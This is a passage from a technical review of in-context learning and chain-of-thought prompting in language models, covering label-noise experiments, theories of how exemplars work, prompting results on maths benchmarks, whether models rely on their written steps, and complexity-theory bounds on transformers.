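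Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied by looking at 17 classification datasets one at a time. They varied the percentage s of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy the model loses for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. With direct answering it averaged 0.309, so making half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. Slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. Most datasets with slopes below 0.1 were ones where the models struggled to do the task at all. The channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their headline results, also had flatter slopes. So both teams' measurements can be right, but the claim that labels hardly matter holds only for certain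 tasks and methods.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels remove information about how inputs map to labels, whereas flipped labels consistently contradict what the model already knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in all the exemplars, so that good reviews became "negative" and bad ones "positive", but left the correct answers to the test questions unchanged. A model that ignores the flipped labels should therefore keep its usual score, and one that follows them should fall below 50%.

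They tested five model families on six two-label tasks, with 16 exemplars for each label. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to about chance at worst. But text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing every answer. This is hard to explain if exemplars only help a model recognise a familiar task.

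In a second test, the labels were "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task. Small models lost much of their accuracy, but large ones lost little. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights stayed near chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above chance.

Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But when the labels were flipped, its accuracy never fell below chance, whereas untuned PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Tuning seems to have strengthened the model's existing associations with words like "positive" more than its ability to learn new ones. Tuning doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and did follow them.

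These results explain much of the disagreement, because Min and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 and smaller models, the kind that mostly rely on what they learned in training. But size is not the only factor. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually reduced accuracy significantly in two families of open models, LLaMa and Falcon, on tasks that the models could do with normal labels.

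### Inferring a known task

The best-known theory of task recognition comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). It starts from the fact that the sentences in a document are related. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer which hidden "concept" θ the document follows. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is an odd document, but the biography concept still fits it best, and under that concept the next word is "Polish".

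In the notation used above for prompts, with exemplars D and a new question x, the prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(y \mid x,D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid x,D,\theta)\; p(\theta \mid x,D)$$

The second factor is the weight that the model gives to each concept after reading the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the weight of a rival concept θ relative to the right one, θ*:

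$$\frac{p(\theta \mid x,D)}{p(\theta^* \mid x,D)} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\, e^{\,k\, r_k(\theta)}, \qquad r_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{p(D,x \mid \theta)}{p(D,x \mid \theta^*)}$$

Here k is the number of exemplars. If the rival explains the exemplars less well on average, r is negative and the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as k grows. For example, if each exemplar is half as probable under the rival, ten exemplars cut its relative weight by a factor of 1,024.

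The difficulty is that real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps make the whole prompt improbable and could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions still become as good as possible with enough exemplars, provided that the evidence in each exemplar outweighs the error from the jumps:

$$\sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

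KLⱼ measures how differently the two concepts predict the j-th token of an exemplar, and the two ε terms bound the error from the exemplar's unnatural start and from the separator. The sum covers every token, so both the question's wording and the answer count as evidence. The theory therefore predicts that longer exemplars work better. It also offers an explanation for the weak effect of random labels, since questions about film reviews still point to the film-review task when their labels are wrong.

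In experiments on artificial text, small models improved when given more or longer exemplars. Like real language models, they were also sensitive to the order of the exemplars and sometimes did better with none. But the proof assumes that the right concept is among those that generated the training data, so it does not cover mappings that are new to the model. Large language models may also not be strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, this property means that the learner's predictions should not drift in a predictable direction as it adds examples it generates itself.

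### Fitting a new mapping

The other main account is that a model runs a small learning algorithm during its forward pass. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked this out for linear regression, where each x is a list of numbers and the answer is y = Wx for some unknown W. The usual way to train W is gradient descent: measure the squared error on the examples and change W a little in the direction that reduces it. If W starts at zero, one step with step size η leads to this prediction for a new x:

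$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a sum of the exemplars' answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. An attention layer, the part of a language model that lets one token draw on others, can compute this kind of sum. Suppose the exemplars are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3 and η is 0.4. Multiplying each exemplar's input by the new one gives weights of 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying that by 0.4/2 gives 6, the correct answer. The model has in effect learned to double numbers without any change to its parameters.

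That shows what an attention layer could do. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified layer on thousands of random regression problems. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. Deeper networks behaved like several gradient steps, with a correction that made them converge faster than plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that transformers learn a method that also uses the curvature of the error.

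If in-context learning works like gradient descent, a model can learn an entirely new mapping from the examples, which fits the success of large models with the labels "foo" and "bar". This account also predicts that wrong labels would ruin performance, because the answers yᵢ enter the sum directly, but they did not for smaller models on familiar tasks. Neither theory alone explains all the label experiments. A large model may well do both, recognizing the task when the labels look familiar and learning the mapping when they don't. The direct evidence for gradient descent comes from small networks trained on regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expect gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

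### Newer models

Exemplars help a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested 12 open models on two Ukrainian tasks, sorting news texts into seven topics and predicting which of seven outcomes a court case had. Ten models gave usable answers, and exemplars added an average of 23.9 points on news but only 3.4 on court cases. Mistral 7B rose from 6.9% to 54.4% on news. Guessing would score about 14%, so much of that gain probably came from showing the model the answer format. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, lost 2.5 points on news and 1.0 on court cases, although neither loss was statistically significant.

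The gap between news and law may have little to do with legal reasoning. The legal exemplars were typically 5,000 to 30,000 characters long, but Ovcharov cut each one to 300 to fit the prompts into small context windows, which may have removed the facts that decided the case.

Exemplars also make a prompt five to eight times longer, and length alone changes a model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network from which it predicts the next token. Ovcharov replaced the exemplars with random text of the same length and measured how far the hidden state moved. In Llama, random text moved it 79% as far as real exemplars did. After subtracting this effect, the remaining movement tended to be larger in models that gained more from exemplars on news, with a rank correlation of 0.65. That correlation is based on ten models and drops to 0.50 without one of them. The control measured only hidden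 states, not how random text would affect accuracy.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a task with a mapping that no model could know in advance. In one version, they placed 16 fruits at random on a four-by-four grid and gave the model a walk between neighbouring fruits, such as "avocado, mango, strawberry". Six pairs of fruits then showed a move of two steps to the right, and the model had to make the same move from another fruit. Each exemplar was a complete puzzle of this kind with the fruits in different places, and it included the answer but no working.

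Three recent closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, were told to name one fruit and explain nothing. Reasoning was off for GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3.7-Plus and set to "low" for Gemini-3.8-Flash. With 32 exemplars, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80%.

Some of the improvement on this task comes from elimination. The six pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that learns to avoid those can guess among the other three. To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk, which destroys the map but still allows elimination. Small Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before, but the closed models did clearly worse, so the closed models must have been using the map. The mapping in the exemplars also mattered, since the Qwen3 models' accuracy fell substantially when random fruits replaced the correct ones in the exemplars' pairs.

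The exemplars changed how much the Qwen3 models relied on the map when they answered, but do not seem to have helped the models build it. The researchers could recover the grid from the hidden states about equally well with and without exemplars.

Exemplars can sharply reduce the accuracy of models that take images. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, had 11 open models sort photographs into four classes, and eight of them lost accuracy as correctly labelled exemplars were added. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 94% to 43% with the first exemplar and was 38% with 64. The model named a valid class every time, so formatting errors don't explain the drop. Rostami attributes it to such models starting to copy the latest label instead of judging the new image.

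Rostami also gave the classes arbitrary names, so that models could learn the mapping only from the exemplars. Two Qwen models with 7 billion weights learned it, reaching 61% and 80% where guessing gives 25%, but most of the other models stayed near chance. The same kind of prompt can evidently make a model lose a skill it had and also teach it a new mapping. With normal class names, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% after a few exemplars, in a single run, but with arbitrary names it scored well above chance.

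### From a handful to thousands

A handful of exemplars should be enough to convey the format, the labels and the topic. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight, and suggested that larger numbers mainly help with the mapping from inputs to labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues' results with "foo" and "bar" as labels support this suggestion, because large models gained more from additional exemplars than small ones did.

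Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that performance can keep improving as examples are added, up to thousands of them, according to *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025). However, *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) found that more examples improved classification and summarization but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning.

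The gain in classification may arise because a larger set of exemplars is more likely to contain one that closely resembles the new question, so the model can reuse its label without working out a general rule. Zou and colleagues separated tasks in which finding the most similar exemplars is enough from those that require understanding all of them. The best models still did well on the first kind at 64,000 tokens, whereas many got much worse on the second at only 16,000.

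Tasks with dozens of labels or more show the same trade-off. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, retrieved the most similar exemplars for each question, so each prompt showed only some of the possible labels. The method set new few-shot records on three datasets of user requests without fine-tuning, although only the larger models made consistent use of longer prompts. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) found that the long-context models of the time had trouble when the prompt included the whole label set.

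Early models gained least from answer-only exemplars on problems that took several steps to solve. GPT-3 could manage three-digit arithmetic from exemplars alone, but in Kojima and colleagues' tests, answer-only exemplars added only about five points on GSM8K. The exemplars could show that the answer should be a number, but the model still had to produce that number without first writing out intermediate results.

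## What written-out steps add, with and without examples

Wei and colleagues tested the same exemplar questions and answers with and without rationales. They used the same model for both, so any difference in accuracy came from the rationales in the prompt or from the steps the model then wrote.

### The first experiment

Wei and colleagues tested five families of model. Instruction-tuned GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM each came in several sizes. The other two were UL2, with 20 billion weights, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. The researchers used their eight hand-written exemplars for four of the five math tests. The fifth, AQuA, is multiple choice, so they used four exemplars from its training set. They did not report results without exemplars.

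The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, on GSM8K and on the easier word problems of MultiArith.

| Model | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with rationales | MultiArith, answers only | MultiArith, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
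| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | 44.0 | 96.2 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

Eight rationales raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K by 39 points. The earlier record was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned and combined with a verifier. When a Python program recomputed the equations in PaLM's rationales, its score rose only to 58.6%, so few of its remaining errors were slips in arithmetic alone.

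Written-out steps did not improve accuracy on single-step problems. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without them in the exemplars, and adding them lowered GPT-3 175B's score from 90.9% to 88.8%. Both models were already doing so well that they had little room to improve.

Results outside mathematics varied more. With rationales, PaLM 540B's score rose from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and from 49.0% to 65.3% at working out dates. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it gained less than two points, and GPT-3 175B lost six.

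The largest gain came on an artificial task, joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". PaLM 540B scored 7.6% with answer-only exemplars and nearly 100% with rationales. Wei and colleagues point out that the exemplars already contain the whole procedure, so the model only has to repeat it with new letters. With rationales for two-word names only, the model also extended the procedure to longer names, scoring 94.8% on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names. Answer-only exemplars failed on these longer names.

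### Small models

The size at which a model starts to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting depends on the model family and the difficulty of the task. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models of around 100 billion weights or more, but smaller models also improved in their own results. PaLM 62B tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith, where even PaLM 8B gained more than 11 points. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the required size has been falling since then as developers fine-tune models for chain-of-thought.

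The small models wrote fluent rationales that made no sense. Many also repeated themselves or never reached an answer the script could read, so some of their lost accuracy comes from failed answer extraction. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.9%, so far below chance that nearly all of its outputs must have lacked a readable answer.

The researchers read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions to see what larger models do better. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 of them, left out a step in 18, and made various other errors in the remaining 7. PaLM 540B fixed a good share of each kind of error. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one first converted the length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8.

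### Who wrote the rationales

To test whether the gain depended on one person's writing style, two more members of the team wrote their own rationales for the same questions. LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% on GSM8K with the original rationales, 15.5% and 17.6% with the new ones, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse set. It scored 12.6% or 12.7% with each of three random sets of exemplars from GSM8K's training data, which had solutions written by crowd workers. All these scores are well above the 6.5% it got with answer-only exemplars, but the best set raised the score by more than twice as much as the terse one.

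On other tasks, scores depended more on who wrote the rationales. When LaMDA had to determine whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, its score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on the writer. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write rationales that worked, but a third wrote one that enabled the model to solve the task perfectly.

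### Three controls

A rationale states the calculation, gives the model more forward passes before the answer, and may help the model retrieve relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three altered prompts. The table shows the results for LaMDA 137B, in percent. ASDiv is a set of word problems, most of which take one or two steps.

| Exemplars contain | GSM8K | ASDiv | Last letters |
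|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 45.9 | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 39.4 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then rationale | 6.1 | 38.6 | 0.0 |
| Rationale, then answer | 14.3 | 46.6 | 77.5 |

The equation alone accounts for nearly all of the gain on ASDiv and none of it on GSM8K, so the words around the equation add little on short problems. On longer ones, LaMDA couldn't turn the question directly into an equation. In one example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which confuses minutes with points. With a full rationale, it worked out 5 points for the second period and a total of 9. The left side of the wrong equation also happens to equal 9, so LaMDA made an arithmetic error too. This control doesn't show which words in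 a rationale are useful.

In the second control, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation. The dots gave it extra passes but no content, and accuracy stayed at the baseline, so extra computation was not enough for this model. This was not quite a full test of extra computation, because a row of dots as long as an equation probably takes fewer passes than a full rationale.

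*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from such "filler tokens" on common tests either, but warns that larger models might. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition problems without reasoning first, and found that adding filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a larger gain for DeepSeek V3, from 54% to about 72% on an addition task with 100 to 500 filler tokens. Filler in front of the question did not help, presumably because the model can't start work on a question it has not yet read. The negative result of 2022 therefore holds for the models of that time, but part of what newer models gain from a rationale may come from the extra computation alone.

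The third control put the rationale after the answer. The exemplars contained the same information as before, but the model had to answer before it wrote any steps. Accuracy again stayed near the baseline on GSM8K, and it fell to zero on the last-letters task. This is good evidence that the rationales in the prompt do little for a model that must answer first. It doesn't show what the steps do when they come first, because a model that writes down a relevant fact and then uses it would produce the same result here as one that works through a calculation.

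### Steps without exemplars

All of these prompts had exemplars, so none could show whether a model needs exemplars to reason in steps. Kojima and colleagues tested this with zero-shot chain-of-thought. They used 12 datasets and 17 models, mainly text-davinci-002, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 model in the first table above.

With the instruction to think step by step, the model solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems, up from 17.7%. On GSM8K its accuracy nearly quadrupled, to 40.7%. On the last-letters task, with names of four words, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. Accuracy improved little or not at all on problems that need only one step or general knowledge. It fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA. Some of the CommonsenseQA rationales were sensible but ended by naming several options, and the script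 then took the first letter it found as the answer. For example, when asked what a person needs to get in shape, the model listed exercise, food and sleep in its rationale and then chose B, C and D together.

The exact wording of the instruction matters a good deal. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" did best, and the word "First," came close at 77.3% accuracy, while "Let's think" gave only 57.5%. Sentences unrelated to reasoning, such as "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%), did no better than a bare question.

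Poorly chosen exemplars can be worse than none. When Kojima and colleagues put rationales for CommonsenseQA questions in front of MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% for the instruction alone. The gap was much smaller on AQuA, which is multiple choice like CommonsenseQA. There, accuracy was 31.9% with the mismatched rationales and 33.5% with the instruction alone. The model seems to have picked up the answer format from the exemplars as well as the practice of writing out steps.

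### Dividing up the gain

The table below compares the results for text-davinci-002 with those for other models. The MultiArith results for two more GPT-3 models come from Kojima and colleagues' appendix. For PaLM 540B on GSM8K, the two zero-shot scores come from Kojima and colleagues and the two few-shot scores from Wei and colleagues. The last four rows divide the gain as described earlier, and the remainder is the part that the two separate gains don't account for. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

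| | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-001, MultiArith | Original GPT-3, MultiArith | PaLM 540B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | 10.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Few-shot direct | 15.6 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 40.7 | 78.7 | 47.8 | 19.0 | 43.0 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 48.7 | 93.0 | 36.8 | 44.3 | 56.9 |
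| Gain from exemplars alone | 5.2 | 16.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Gain from steps alone | 30.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 | 15.7 | 30.5 |
| Gain from both | 38.3 | 75.3 | 28.8 | 41.0 | 44.4 |
| Remainder | 2.8 | −1.8 | −17.0 | 20.5 | 8.5 |

Steps alone add at least three times as much as exemplars alone in every column, which is the firmest result in the table. The result also holds when both zero-shot conditions use the plain phrase "The answer is" to extract the answer, which changes the gain from steps for text-davinci-002 to 28.0 points on GSM8K and 56.6 on MultiArith.

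It is much less clear how exemplars and steps combine. For text-davinci-002, the remainder is close to zero on both tests, as if their effects simply added up, but chance could produce remainders of that size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and MultiArith has 600, so a remainder calculated from four accuracies has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, if the four are treated as independent.

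Exemplars and written-out steps interact differently in the other two GPT-3 models, so a result from one model can't be taken as a general rule. The original GPT-3 gained 20.5 points more from the two together than the sum of their separate gains. It was a base model, so it may have needed exemplars to see what a worked solution should look like. For text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-tuned version, the combined gain was 17.0 points less than the sum, and the model did 11 points worse with rationale exemplars than with the instruction alone.

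Results for the mixed case, which would split the remainder further, are missing for all of these models. Kojima and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM had published few details of their training data, so outsiders could not tell how many step-by-step solutions each model had already seen.

These results are for models from 2022. Sprague and colleagues later ran the same four kinds of prompt on a range of models up to 2024 and found that written-out steps help mainly in mathematics and symbolic tasks. The benefit of exemplars has shrunk more than the benefit of the steps. On GSM8K, adding eight exemplars to zero-shot chain-of-thought raised text-davinci-002's score by 8 points. In 2025 tests by Cheng and colleagues, the same exemplars still helped weak and older models but no longer improved on zero-shot chain-of-thought for strong recent ones.

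### Whether models use the steps they write

A higher score with written-out steps doesn't prove that the answer depends on what the steps contain. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA 137B's rationales that ended in correct answers on GSM8K, and nearly all were sound. But a model could in principle write a sound rationale and get its answer some other way. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the rationale by cutting it off partway and measuring how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from there.

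Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this chance of success the potential. For a question x with correct answer y*, the potential of the first t − 1 tokens of a rationale r is

$$\mathrm{pot}(r_{<t};\,x) = P(y = y^* \mid x,\, r_{<t})$$

The researchers estimated the potential of a partial rationale by having the model finish it 128 times and calculating the share of correct answers. If the potential is 0.2 before a step and 0.7 after it, that step got the model past something it usually fails at. Steps that don't change the potential can still be useful, because the model may need to carry out a long multiplication even if it always gets it right.

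Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential, averaged over correct rationales, never falls from one token to the next. This is because the average leaves out runs that end in a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a potential of 0.5, and its next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Over all runs, the average stays at 0.5. But among the runs that end in a correct answer, 80% took the step that raised the potential, so their average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A rising average is therefore no evidence that reasoning works, and the shape of individual curves is more informative.

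The main tests used AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and six open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Bachmann and colleagues kept only problems that the model sometimes failed and split each correct rationale into 20 parts. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the rationales had a part that raised the potential by at least 40 points. Between 5% and 41% had a drop of at least 30 points, often because the model had tried a promising approach that didn't work. In fewer than half of the rationales, the potential rose without a noticeable setback.

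*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports similar curves for a small reasoning model. On successful attempts, the chance of success usually rose in several stages, while on failed ones it stayed low and fluctuated. Most changes were small, and a few were large.

A person would not always pick out the parts that matter. In one AIME problem, a Qwen model set up and solved most of a system of equations with little change in its potential. The potential jumped when the model substituted the solution into an earlier equation, which looks like the easy part. In another problem, the potential jumped at the word "corresponding", apparently because that word led the model to state its values instead of calculating further.

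Some rationales did not help the model reach its answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20% of the correct rationales on AIME still had a potential below 5% just before the end, and Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all such cases to lucky guesses. The share was zero for the much larger Qwen3-32B, and under 2% for every model on a 500-problem selection from MATH. This suggests that correct answers are seldom lucky guesses when the problems are not too hard for the model.

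A second way to test whether the steps contain usable information is to give part of a model's rationale to a weaker model and see if it helps. Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's rationale was enough to improve a weaker model's accuracy on AIME, even when the models came from different developers.

But the weaker model could be copying an answer that the stronger one had written. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoning that Travels*, using three stronger and four weaker reasoning models. They cut each rationale into ten parts and gave the weaker model one more part at a time. In one condition it had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first.

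On AIME, when the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the correct number had appeared in the borrowed steps, but when they could continue, 88.1% came before it had appeared. Some of those early successes needed no help, since the weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of the problems alone. Xinyuan Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at 494 cases in which the model had failed without the borrowed steps and the steps did not yet contain the answer. About half of these borrowed texts supplied an approach to the problem, and about half supplied intermediate results. A language model classified the texts, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 cases they checked.

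On hard mathematics, then, half a solution does little to help a model unless it can write out the rest before answering. This is not true of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When models had to answer immediately there, 64.4% of their first correct answers came before the text had given the answer, because the weaker models could often recall or guess it.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes a more direct intervention. At 90 points where a small model already had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying there was an error and giving a wrong answer. When the model then had to answer at once, it was right in 32.2% of cases and gave the inserted answer in 64.4%. The text affects the answer, although it is easier for a model to follow a stated conclusion than to rely on a chain of steps.

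A model can also reach a right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one without outside interference. The same study took 379 places in the reasoning where the model would have answered correctly if stopped, and found that letting it continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average. Kojima and colleagues had seen text-davinci-002 do this in 2022. Their question asked how much a ferris wheel ride cost Adam, who bought 13 fair tickets at 9 dollars each and had 4 left after the ride. With zero-shot chain-of-thought, the model correctly worked out 81 dollars, but then subtracted that from the price of all 13 tickets and answered 36.

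## Why writing steps changes what a model can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token of a text through the same stack of layers. The number of layers limits how many operations a model can carry out in sequence before producing its next token. Since 2023, several teams have worked out mathematically how much more a model can compute when it writes out steps.

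### Fixed depth

In each layer, a token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens, using their hidden states from the previous layer. A model with 50 layers can therefore apply at most 50 layers in sequence before it produces the first token of the answer. A longer prompt lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add more layers to that sequence.

Writing a token lets the model do more steps of computation, one after another. The model picks each token from the top layer's output and feeds it into the bottom layer at the next position, where all the layers can process it again. With a 60-token rationale, a 50-layer model makes 61 passes to reach the first token of its answer, so its computation can run through up to 3,050 layers in sequence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this length the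 "effective depth".

A model can send information from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing a token. Later tokens can also draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, but only from lower layers to higher ones, which adds no depth. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, so if the next step needs an intermediate result, the model usually has to write that result down.

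### Following a shuffle

Suppose five numbered balls stand in a row. The instruction "5 2 3 4 1" means that the ball in fifth place moves to first, the ball in first place moves to fifth, and the other three stay where they are. The task, which mathematicians call composing permutations, is to find the order of the balls after a list of such instructions.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
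| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| 5 2 3 4 1 | 1 3 4 5 2 |

A model that writes down the row after each instruction needs only the latest row and the next instruction to work out the next one, so the same few layers are enough whether the list has three instructions or three thousand.

A model that answers at once has to get to the last row in a single pass. It can merge the first two instructions into a single rearrangement while it merges the next two, and then merge the results, rather than take the instructions one at a time. A list of 1,000 instructions then takes only 10 rounds. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

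Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the intermediate rows written out, the models solved the task well. The score for models that wrote out the rows was the share of cases in which they predicted every token of the steps correctly, a stricter test than checking only the answer.

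The intermediate rows also give a model more to learn from during training, which could have explained the difference. So Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same rows without reading them back as input, and these models also failed.

A model can process some long lists without writing steps. In Wei and colleagues' coin-flip task, it only has to count the flips, in any order, and check whether the total is odd. Attention can average over all the tokens at once, and in experiments by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, a single layer was enough for this kind of problem. So a lack of depth alone can't explain why writing steps helps on the coin task.

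### The theorems

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the difference precise with circuits of simple logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. In the class NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when a model merges instructions in pairs. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. The theorems rely on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹.

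According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. Feng and colleagues apply this limit to two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime to keep them small. They prove that, for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows only polynomially with problem size, there is a size at which no such transformer can answer every problem correctly without writing steps.

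A transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out the steps. The proof uses a transformer with five layers, each with five attention heads, the units that fetch information from other tokens. At each step, the transformer carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. For example, working modulo 7, it would rewrite (2 + 3) × 4 as 5 × 4 and then as 6.

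Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, ask how many steps are necessary. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens on an input of n tokens, they prove that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big)$$

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) operations. The left side therefore means that a transformer can simulate such a machine by writing one token per operation. The right side limits what the transformer can do with those tokens, and the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The results for different numbers of steps are as follows.

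| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, but still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as tracking the 120 possible orders of five balls |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

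Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. A polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for large models, since each step takes a full pass through the model.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. T written steps are enough for a model to compute anything a circuit with T gates can compute. At each step, the model writes the value of one gate, using attention to look up the two earlier values that the gate takes as inputs. It identifies each gate from the token's position.

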